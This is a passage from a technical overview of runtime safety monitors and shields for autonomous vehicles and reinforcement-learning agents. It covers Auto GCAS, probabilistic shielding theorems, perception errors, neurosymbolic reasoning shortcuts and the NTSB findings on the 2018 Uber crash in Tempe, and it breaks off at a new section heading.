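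Each "save" is a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In two cases in 2020, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, according to Popular Science, but the Air Force still credited the system with saving their lives. That seems fair, since the pull-up had already begun. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes into terrain. The number of saves isn't enough to confirm that figure, because it doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent.

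The system's impressive record has led other forces to buy it. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit it to its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

### Limiting unwanted interventions

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled the aircraft up too early would ruin their missions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A false alarm only makes the aircraft climb, but it can lead to deaths if pilots then fly without the system's protection.

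The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. They can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

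To decide how late the system should act, researchers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. From the results, they decided that the system isn't a nuisance if it acts with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

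That leaves little room for error. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was descending at more than 900 feet per second, so it fell about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds. The system can wait this long only because it predicts the recovery accurately. With a less accurate model of the aircraft, it would need larger buffers and would cause more unwanted recoveries.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a monitor can work in service, but its primary controller is a trained pilot who rarely needs it. A learned controller might reach its limits far more often. Castrejon describes two test aircraft, a Learjet and the X-62A, on which monitors check experimental flight software. If the software takes the aircraft outside a restricted range of speeds and manoeuvres, a human pilot takes over as the backup controller.

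### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor needs a valid model of how the vehicle moves. Engineers can allow for some error by giving the model a range of possible winds or road conditions. The monitor then checks every path the vehicle could take within that range, not just one predicted path. A wider range makes the guarantee more credible but leaves fewer states that the monitor can count as safe. If conditions fall outside the range, the guarantee no longer holds. Long predictions are also less reliable than short ones, because small errors grow over time.

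A monitor also needs adequate sensor readings, so Auto GCAS tests its own inputs. If the navigation system reported that an upside-down aircraft was upright, pulling up would send it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, which avoids making things worse but leaves the pilot unprotected.

The calculation must finish on time. At 20 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 2 metres of stopping distance. Nesti and colleagues note that graphics processors make neural networks faster on average, but with highly variable running times. The monitor can easily handle a late network by switching to the backup when no command arrives. A delay in the monitor itself is much more dangerous, so it needs hardware and software with a known maximum running time. This is one reason to prefer a few simple manoeuvres to an elaborate search for the best one.

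Finally, the fallback must work from every state the monitor allows. A car can usually stop, and a helicopter can land or hover. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but it can circle until it runs short of fuel. Some spacecraft have a better fallback, because they can drift without using any fuel in an orbit that stays clear of other objects.

Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train, so its monitor should treat the crossing as a no-stopping zone and check before the car enters that it can reach the other side. If the monitor waits until the car is on the tracks, braking may be the wrong response.

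### When no safe fallback exists

Events can push a car out of its safe set. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. Even if the car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it will still be travelling at about 15 m/s when it reaches her. The monitor should brake anyway, but it can't guarantee that the car will stop in time. To guarantee that, the car would have had to pass the van at no more than about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h), or slower once its response time is included. A monitor can enforce such a limit only if its rules cover people the sensors can't yet detect.

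Sometimes even slowing down doesn't help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a busy motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go. A rule against being in this position would keep the car off every motorway with more than two lanes, which they compare to leaving it in the car park.

They therefore replace "never be in an accident" with "never cause an accident". This makes a proof possible, but the guarantee is weaker. A car that complies perfectly can still be in a fatal crash if another driver is to blame under the rules.

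Two monitors can also require incompatible responses. An aircraft might need to climb to avoid a mountain and descend to avoid another aircraft. With separate monitors, the software can deal with the most serious danger first, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that the aircraft may then break another limit, such as the boundary of its permitted airspace. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit, but it costs much more to develop. AFRL, Lockheed Martin and NASA have built one that handles both terrain and other aircraft. If no manoeuvre satisfies every limit, the designers have to decide in advance which limit to break.

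## What can a shield guarantee for a learning agent?

A shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a written rule. Software computes the shield from the rule and a model of the environment, so engineers don't have to find every dangerous situation themselves. They can work out by hand when a car approaching a wall must brake, but few rules are that simple. If the rule allows no risk, a shield can enforce it without changing any behaviour that was already safe. If the rule allows a small probability of failure, no shield that only watches the agent can guarantee both enforcement and no change to safe behaviour in every environment.

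Researchers developed these shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (how it chooses actions) to collect more reward in the long run. Because the agent learns to avoid crashes by crashing, this training is acceptable in a video game but unsafe on a road.

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. On an icy road, for example, braking 10 metres before a crossing might lead to "stopped in time" with a probability of 0.95 and to "in the crossing" with a probability of 0.05. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

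### A shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. An agent controls the valve and tries to save heating energy, but it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

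The engineers first write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), and the same rule with "open" and "close" exchanged

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now. These are all safety rules in the technical sense, because any violation shows up after a finite time. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety rule, since no finite record could show that it had failed.

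Next, the engineers write down a model, which here is just the limits on the flows. The model can leave out the heater because none of the rules involve energy.

Software then turns the rules and the model into a game. Each second, the agent chooses a valve position and an imaginary opponent chooses any flows that the model permits. The agent loses if a rule is ever broken. The software works backwards from the losing positions:

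- At 98 litres, with the valve committed to stay open for one more second, the opponent can bring the level to 100. The agent loses.
- At 96 litres, with two more seconds to go, the opponent can bring the level to 98 with one second to go, which is a losing position.
- At 94 litres, opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds, and the opponent can bring the level to 96 with two to go. Opening the valve therefore loses.

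At 93 litres, opening the valve is safe because the level can reach at most 99 before the agent may close it again. While the valve is closed, the level can fall by 3 litres in three seconds, so the agent may close it only at 4 litres or above.

The remaining positions are called winning states and form the safe set. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of this set and always leaves at least one action available. The tank game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

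A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with an already trained agent that wasn't designed for shielding. But an agent that trains with replacement may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Like any monitor, the shield relies on a valid model and correct sensor readings. In this construction, if the water rose faster than the model allows, the software would count the game as won and stop blocking actions. An alarm for that case would be sensible.

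### How shields affected learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks.

| Task | Rules | Time to compute shield | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Avoid walls; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Faster learning, same top reward |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only a shielded agent found the best path |
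| Simulated car circling a block | Avoid walls | 2 seconds | Faster learning, no crashes |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | Not reported | Same score, no violations |
| Water tank | As above | Under 1 second | Same best policy, found sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. A large penalty for unsafe actions was a poor substitute for a shield. In the smaller grid, the agent trained with the penalty never reached the top reward.

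Restricting an agent can help it learn because the shield contains knowledge about the environment that agents without a shield had to acquire through accidents. In the grids, the agent also learned from each action the shield rejected. But these are small problems, and the shields for the two grids used exact models. A model that overestimated the dangers would block useful actions and could lower the reward.

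*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) reports similar results with TempestPy, a software library that adds shields to standard training programs. In one task, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. With a shield, it earned a high reward early and fell only a few times. In another task, an opponent patrols the grid, and the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably. TempestPy currently works only for environments with few states.

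### Two guarantees when no risk is acceptable

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, relative to the model, their shields have two properties. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call them strong safety and strong permissiveness:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the combination of agent and shield is safe.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's policy is already safe, the shield never changes any of its actions.

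Strong permissiveness is useful when rules change during operation. A robot exploring a building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a rule. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute a separate shield for each possible obstacle in advance. When the robot discovers several obstacles, the software keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. In some states, however, one shield might allow only a left turn and another only a right turn, leaving the robot no allowed action. The software removes these dead ends, then any states that have become dead ends as a result, and so on. This process loses no safe options, because each original shield blocked only what it had to.

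The advance computation took a few minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and computing a new shield from scratch was up to five times slower. To stay safe in the meantime, the robot treats everything beyond the range of its sensors as an obstacle and keeps its old shield until it can safely switch to a new one. This works for stationary obstacles, but a car in moving traffic could not wait several seconds for an update.

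### Why both guarantees fail when some risk is acceptable

A shield that tolerates no risk blocks every action with any chance of leading to failure. Heck and colleagues tested one in a small corridor with slippery floors and a pit. The shield left only 2 percent of a reward-seeking agent's actions unchanged. Designers may therefore prefer to set a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of failure per trip, and count a policy as safe if its overall probability of failure is within that limit.

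Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of an unsafe outcome, there is an environment in which no shield has both strong safety and strong permissiveness. The proof needs only a simple environment, such as one where a coin toss sends a robot into either a left room or a right room. Each room has a safe exit and a shortcut that always destroys the robot, and the limit on the probability of destruction is 0.5.

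| In the left room | In the right room | Probability of destruction | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exit | Safe exit | 0 | Yes |
| Shortcut | Safe exit | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe exit | Shortcut | 0.5 | Yes |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 1 | No |

Now suppose the robot lands in the left room and chooses the shortcut. Blocking it would disturb the safe policy in the second row, so a strongly permissive shield must allow it. The same argument applies to the right room and the policy in the third row. But a shield that allows both shortcuts also allows the policy in the last row, which always destroys the robot.

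The limit applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only one. When the robot is in the left room, its history doesn't show what it would have done in the right room. This doesn't matter when the limit is zero, because any possible run that ends in failure makes a policy unsafe.

The same argument works for limits other than 0.5. For example, it works for a limit of 1 percent if the robot reaches the coin toss on only 2 percent of its trips and the other trips are harmless.

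### Why delta-shields can exceed the limit

Before this proof, a common practical solution was the delta-shield, which blocks actions that raise the risk too much. It compares the lowest probability of failure the agent can achieve now with the lowest it could achieve after the action. The designer chooses a number δ between 0 and 1, and the shield blocks the action if δ times the second probability is greater than the first. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the risk.

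Such a shield doesn't keep the total risk within a limit, though people often assume it does. An example from Heck and colleagues works like a trip in three stages. The last stage always carries a 10 percent risk of failure. In each of the first two stages, the robot can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10 percent risk. If the limit is 20 percent, one shortcut keeps the total risk within it, at 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, but two exceed it, at 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent.

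At the first stage, the lowest achievable risk is 10 percent and the shortcut raises it to 19 percent. That is less than double, so the delta-shield allows it. If the robot survives, the lowest achievable risk at the second stage is again 10 percent, and the shield allows the second shortcut for the same reason. The shield does not account for the risk already taken, so the total risk reaches 27.1 percent. With ten optional shortcuts in a row, the total risk would reach 69 percent.

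TempestPy has a similar weakness. It blocks an action if the risk would exceed a threshold even when the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold", which is true of each action considered separately. But on the three-stage trip with a threshold of 20 percent, the shield would allow both shortcuts, at 19 percent risk each, and the total risk of the trip would exceed the threshold. The problem disappears when the threshold is zero, as in the task with the patrolling opponent.

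### Shields that keep a record of risk

An optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far, and assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every situation that didn't arise. On the three-stage trip, the limit leaves 10 percentage points for extra risk. The first shortcut uses 9 of them and the second would use another 8.1, so the shield blocks the second. But in the example with two rooms, the shield allows either shortcut, because it assumes the robot would have taken the safe exit in the other room. An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the agent's risk exceed the limit.

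A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have done the worst possible thing elsewhere. It allows a risky action only after the agent has been cautious enough to compensate. On the three-stage trip, it blocks the first shortcut but allows the second. In the two rooms, it blocks both shortcuts. A pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but it interferes with many safe policies.

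A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It keeps the risk within the limit, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows only the left shortcut and another allows only the right one. A third allows each shortcut with a probability of up to 0.5. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, so someone has to choose which safe policies to give up.

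One solution is to use the agent's own behaviour to choose which actions the shield allows. The software starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the actions the agent tried to take. It adds each one to the allowed set if the worst-case risk of the whole set stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, because allowing a risky but useless action early can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later.

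The software can also build the shield while the agent is operating, but must update it only between runs. If it updated the shield during a run in the two-room example, it would allow the shortcut in whichever room the robot entered first, because that one shortcut would appear to be within the limit. The first run would therefore always destroy the robot.

Heck and colleagues measured how often each shield let the agent's actions through. The table shows their results for an agent that ignores safety in two simulated drone-delivery tasks, one with 1,859 states and one with about 87,000. The limit on the probability of failure is 20 percent.

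| Shield | Always within the limit? | Leaves all safe policies alone? | Small task: failures | Small task: actions allowed | Large task: failures | Large task: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | Yes | Only if the limit is zero | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Delta (factor) | No | No | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Delta (fixed increase) | No | No | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
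| Optimistic | No | Yes | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | No | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from a log | Yes | No | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built during operation | Yes | No | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The ordinary delta-shield behaves like the classical one here because the drone always has a completely safe option at the start. The delta-shield limits risk relative to the lowest achievable risk, so when that is zero, it permits no risk. The version that permits a fixed increase is unpredictable. It had no effect in the small task, but in the large one it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than any shield with a guarantee. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit.

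The shields built from experience come close to saturated ones and make good use of the permitted risk, but they perform less well for an agent that acts at random. In the small drone task, the shield built from a random agent's log allowed no more actions than the classical shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats the same sequence of actions. A simpler shield that considers only the current state allowed up to 81 percent of that agent's actions, compared with 72 percent.

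The shields needed only modest computing resources. The slowest checked about 700 actions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. Most of the shields built from a log came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps. Heck and colleagues did not report how the shields affected reward, and a shield that allows more actions doesn't necessarily allow the most valuable ones.

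### Asking the agent to plan its risks

The impossibility proof applies to shields that receive only the agent's history and its proposed action. An agent that also declares how it will allocate its permitted risk can avoid the problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, the agent must assign a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, can't exceed its current budget.

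In the two-room example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin toss, it might assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The shield would then allow the shortcut on the left and block it on the right. The robot could also choose the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each room and take the shortcut half the time. It could not assign 1 to both, because the average would exceed 0.5. The robot can therefore follow any safe policy, but no unsafe ones.

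This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent supplies the missing information about what it would do in the other room. But developers have to train the agent to assign budgets, so they can't simply attach this shield to an existing controller.

### Learning the model from samples

All the guarantees so far assume that engineers know the relevant probabilities. If they don't, they can estimate these probabilities by trying each action many times in each state. Suppose an agent brakes on a patch of simulated ice 100 times and never slides. The simplest estimate of the probability of sliding is zero, and a shield based on that estimate would allow the agent to brake there as late as on a dry road.

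Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval that probably contains the true value, and compute the shield for the worst values in all the intervals. To be 95 percent confident that every interval is correct, they have to divide the remaining 5 percent among all the unknown probabilities. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, 100 tries without a slide are enough to conclude only that the probability of sliding is below about 10 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take more than 10 million such tries of that one action in that one state. By comparison, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9999 percent with the same upper bound only doubles the number of tries.

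If the intervals are correct, the risk stays within the limit during and after training. The 95 percent is the confidence in the shield as a whole, not the share of trips that are safe. If a fleet of cars shared one learned shield and an interval was wrong, every car would have the same fault. The samples in these experiments came from a simulator, so the guarantee applies on a real road only if the simulator's probabilities match those of the road.

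A shield learned only from samples can't guarantee zero risk, because an event that never occurred in the samples may still be possible. To rule out such events, engineers must already know which transitions can happen, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With somewhat more, the shield worked but the agent earned less reward. With many samples, the reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the exact model. Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards from the start, but they frequently exceeded the permitted risk when samples were limited.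 Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is much stronger evidence of safety than the measured rates.

### Shielding without a model

Some environments have too many states to sample one by one. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a shield that uses a neural network, called a critic, instead of a model. The critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action, where a cost is a number such as a penalty for entering a hazardous area. The agent again has a budget. If its planned actions would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the action the critic rates as safest, with just enough probability to bring the average within budget.

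The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. If the critic's largest error is Δ, the expected total cost is at most

limit + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is wrong by at most 0.1 adds up to 20 to the limit. The limits in the experiments were only 5 and 10. For a large neural network, nobody usually knows Δ, so engineers can't calculate the bound for a real system. The bound also applies to the average cost over many runs, so individual runs can cost far more. The proof that shielding doesn't sacrifice reward covers only environments without randomness.

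ProSh still did well in practice. The researchers compared it with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs for each.

| Task | Cost with ProSh | Reward with ProSh |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | Always within the limit | Higher than three of the five rivals |
| Hopper (hopping robot) | Always within the limit | Lower than one rival that was also safe |
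| Point Circle and Car Circle | Within the limit after a few steps | Higher than the only other safe algorithm |
| Point Goal | Close to the limit, with some violations | Lower than two less safe rivals |
| Car Goal | Average within the limit, but some variation above it | Slightly lower than two less safe rivals |

In the two "Goal" tasks, where the robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards, the only algorithm that always stayed within the limit earned almost no reward. ProSh is a better compromise when occasional violations are tolerable, such as a small robot bumping into a padded wall. For a car near pedestrians, an unknown critic error is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, so engineers would do better to model the few quantities that matter, such as distances and speeds, and use a shield that tolerates no risk within that model.

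## What if the system misreads the world?

A car can always obey the rule "stop for pedestrians" and still hit one, because the rule applies only to what the software labels a pedestrian. Perception errors therefore limit how safe the whole system can be, and proving that the car obeys the rule doesn't change that limit.

### How missed pedestrians add up

Suppose a network fails to recognise 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians a car has to stop for. A fleet that meets 10 million of them would miss 1,000. Proving the rule layer correct for every possible input would not change that number. Not every miss would end in a collision, since pedestrians also watch out for cars.

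A second detector greatly reduces the number of missed pedestrians if it fails independently of the first. Suppose the car also has lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the lidar detector also misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. Both detectors would then miss the same person once in 100 million encounters, and the fleet could expect 0.1 misses instead of 1,000. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same multiplication of failure rates for cars that combine cameras, lidar and radar, provided the failures are independent.

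Real detectors share some of their misses, because heavy rain affects both sensors and an unusual posture can confuse both networks.

| Detectors | Share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses | Pedestrians missed in 10 million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1,000 |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Two | 1% | 10 |
| Two | 5% | 50 |
| Two | 20% | 200 |

If the detectors share 5 percent of their misses, about 50 remain, 500 times as many as if the detectors failed independently. Improving the second detector in easy conditions wouldn't help, since nearly all the remaining misses happen in conditions where both detectors fail.

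Measuring the overlap takes a lot of data. By the 3/T reasoning used for failure-free testing, engineers need about 300 misses by the first detector, all caught by the second, to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the overlap is below 1 percent. At one miss per 10,000 pedestrians, that takes 3 million encounters, and someone has to establish what was on the road in each one. Showing that the overlap is below 0.01 percent would take 300 million encounters.

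### When a symbol has the wrong meaning

A network can also make the right decision every time while its symbols mean the wrong things. This is a failure of symbol grounding, the link between a symbol such as "pedestrian" and the things it should refer to, and it can happen without lowering the system's test score.

The failure arises because labelling every object in every picture takes a lot of work, so developers often label only the correct decision, stop or go. During training, a network then learns meanings for the symbols that make the rules give that decision. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the danger with the network that labels pedestrians as "red light". The car has to stop for both, so no training example corrects the mistake.

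Now suppose an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency if nobody is in the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on, as its rule permits.

This is a reasoning shortcut, a learned solution that satisfies the rules while giving the symbols unintended meanings. It also undermines two benefits people expect from symbols, accurate explanations and safety proofs. The car's explanation would cite a red light when it had stopped for a person. A proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on would not cover pedestrians it classifies as red lights.

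Marra and colleagues give an even simpler case. A network receives images of three handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits it predicts must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### Counting the possible meanings

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the number of ways a network can assign meanings to its symbols and still get every training decision right. The formula assumes an idealised network that always gives the same symbols to the same situation.

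The car can face an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, or a red light and a pedestrian together. On an empty road, the network must report neither symbol, since any other report would stop the car. In each of the other three situations, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, because all three reports stop the car. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments, only one of which is correct. In 15 of the 27, the ambulance would drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian ahead.

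The same method shows how much each remedy would help the car.

| What developers add to the stop/go decisions | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Correct symbols for scenes with a pedestrian and no red light | 9 |
| A requirement that different situations get different symbols | 6 |
| Correct decisions for the ambulance in emergencies | 4 |
| A design in which each symbol can depend only on its own object | 1 |

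The four assignments that remain once the ambulance's decisions are taken into account all report pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is also present, and this difference affects neither vehicle. The six in the row above are more dangerous because one of them swaps the two symbols completely.

More examples of the original task wouldn't remove any of the 27, because the count already assumes that training covers every situation. The ambiguity comes from the rule, in which "pedestrian" and "red light" play identical roles. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries and treats the search for alternative meanings as a constraint puzzle, checking whether the rules leave exactly one solution. Developers could run a check like this before training, while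 they can still add a task or a rule.

### How often shortcuts happen, and what prevents them

Training won't necessarily find one of the 26 wrong assignments, so Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained networks with three neurosymbolic methods to check: DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of each decision from the rules; semantic loss; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use a penalty based on fuzzy logic. In one task, a network had to report two handwritten digits after training only on their sum. The training data included every pair of digits, and the researchers collected 30 accurate networks for each method. Shortcuts appeared in 97 percent of the networks trained with DeepProbLog, 83 percent with semantic loss and all of those with Logic Tensor Networks.

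The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers forced the networks to process each digit separately. This is easy when the digits are in two separate images, but much harder on a road, where a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same picture and one may partly hide the other.

Separate processing wasn't enough when the training data had gaps. In another addition task, the networks trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each of those 16 pairs were either both even or both odd. A network could then read even digits as odd ones, and odd digits as even ones, and still get all the sums right. The table gives digit-recognition scores for the networks, all of which processed the digits separately. The scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and false reports.

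| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for some digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward for using all the symbols | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus reconstructing the image from the symbols | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the networks scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but recognised almost no digits. No remedy worked well alone for any method, and the best combination depended on the method. Training the networks on an extra task was more reliable. On a different set of digits, networks that learned only to add scored 0 for recognising the digits, while those that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored 98 or more with all three methods.

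The researchers then used real driving scenes. A network predicted 21 facts about each scene, such as whether the road was clear, and DeepProbLog used them to choose among four actions. They chose this method because it guarantees that the actions obey the rules.

| Training | Score for actions | Score for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Reward for using all the symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
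| Labels for the facts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The network that chose actions best was poor at reporting facts, so a developer who looked only at the actions would have picked the wrong one. Training with labels for the facts improved the reporting most, but made the choice of actions slightly worse. Even then, the score for facts barely exceeded 60. For left turns, many of the labels were wrong, and the networks learned to repeat the errors.

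Another approach needs only one labelled example of each concept. The network compares new images with these examples, which ties each symbol to a real instance of its concept. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that this provably reduces shortcuts if the concepts are reasonably easy to tell apart, but that existing versions need a training penalty written specially for each task.

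Uncertainty estimates can reveal a shortcut without removing it. Marconato and colleagues' overview lists ensembles, which are groups of networks trained on the same task, among the ways to flag shortcuts. Suppose an ensemble contained all 27 assignments in equal numbers. With a pedestrian ahead and no red light, every network would output something that stops the car, but only two thirds would output a pedestrian. The car could safely stop on that evidence, but the ambulance's software should treat the disagreement as a reason not to use its exception for red lights. This works only if the networks differ, since networks that all learned the same shortcut would give the same output.

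Developers can avoid most shortcuts by training a pedestrian detector directly on labelled pictures of pedestrians. They then have to deal with ordinary recognition errors and the rules that turn a label into an action.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than enough time to stop. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes what the software did in that time.

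| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
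| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever a label changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software disregarded the evidence of that movement each time it gave her a new label. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, every path it predicted kept her out of the car's way.

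The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if the label stayed the same, so keeping the label stable might have mattered as much as getting it right.

At 1.2 seconds, the software detected an emergency. Its designers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If the car could then no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

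The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

We can roughly estimate the effect of the wrong predictions from the recorded speeds and distances. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and had to build up to that gradually, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 48 metres from Herzberg when the software first labelled her a bicycle, and could still just have stopped if the software had predicted her path correctly. By the time the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres remained. Braking as hard as the car and road allowed, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took effect. If the brakes needed 0.3 seconds to take effect, the car would have hit her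 at about 20 miles per hour.

The braking software worked as designed, so a proof that it followed its braking rules would have been correct. But the rules were badly chosen, and they turned uncertainty about an object's label into a failure to brake. A rule based only on positions, such as "slow down for anything moving towards the lane", would have relied much less on the label.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy. It named the distracted operator as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

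After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made this estimate itself, after its engineers had studied the crash.

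### A stopped school bus

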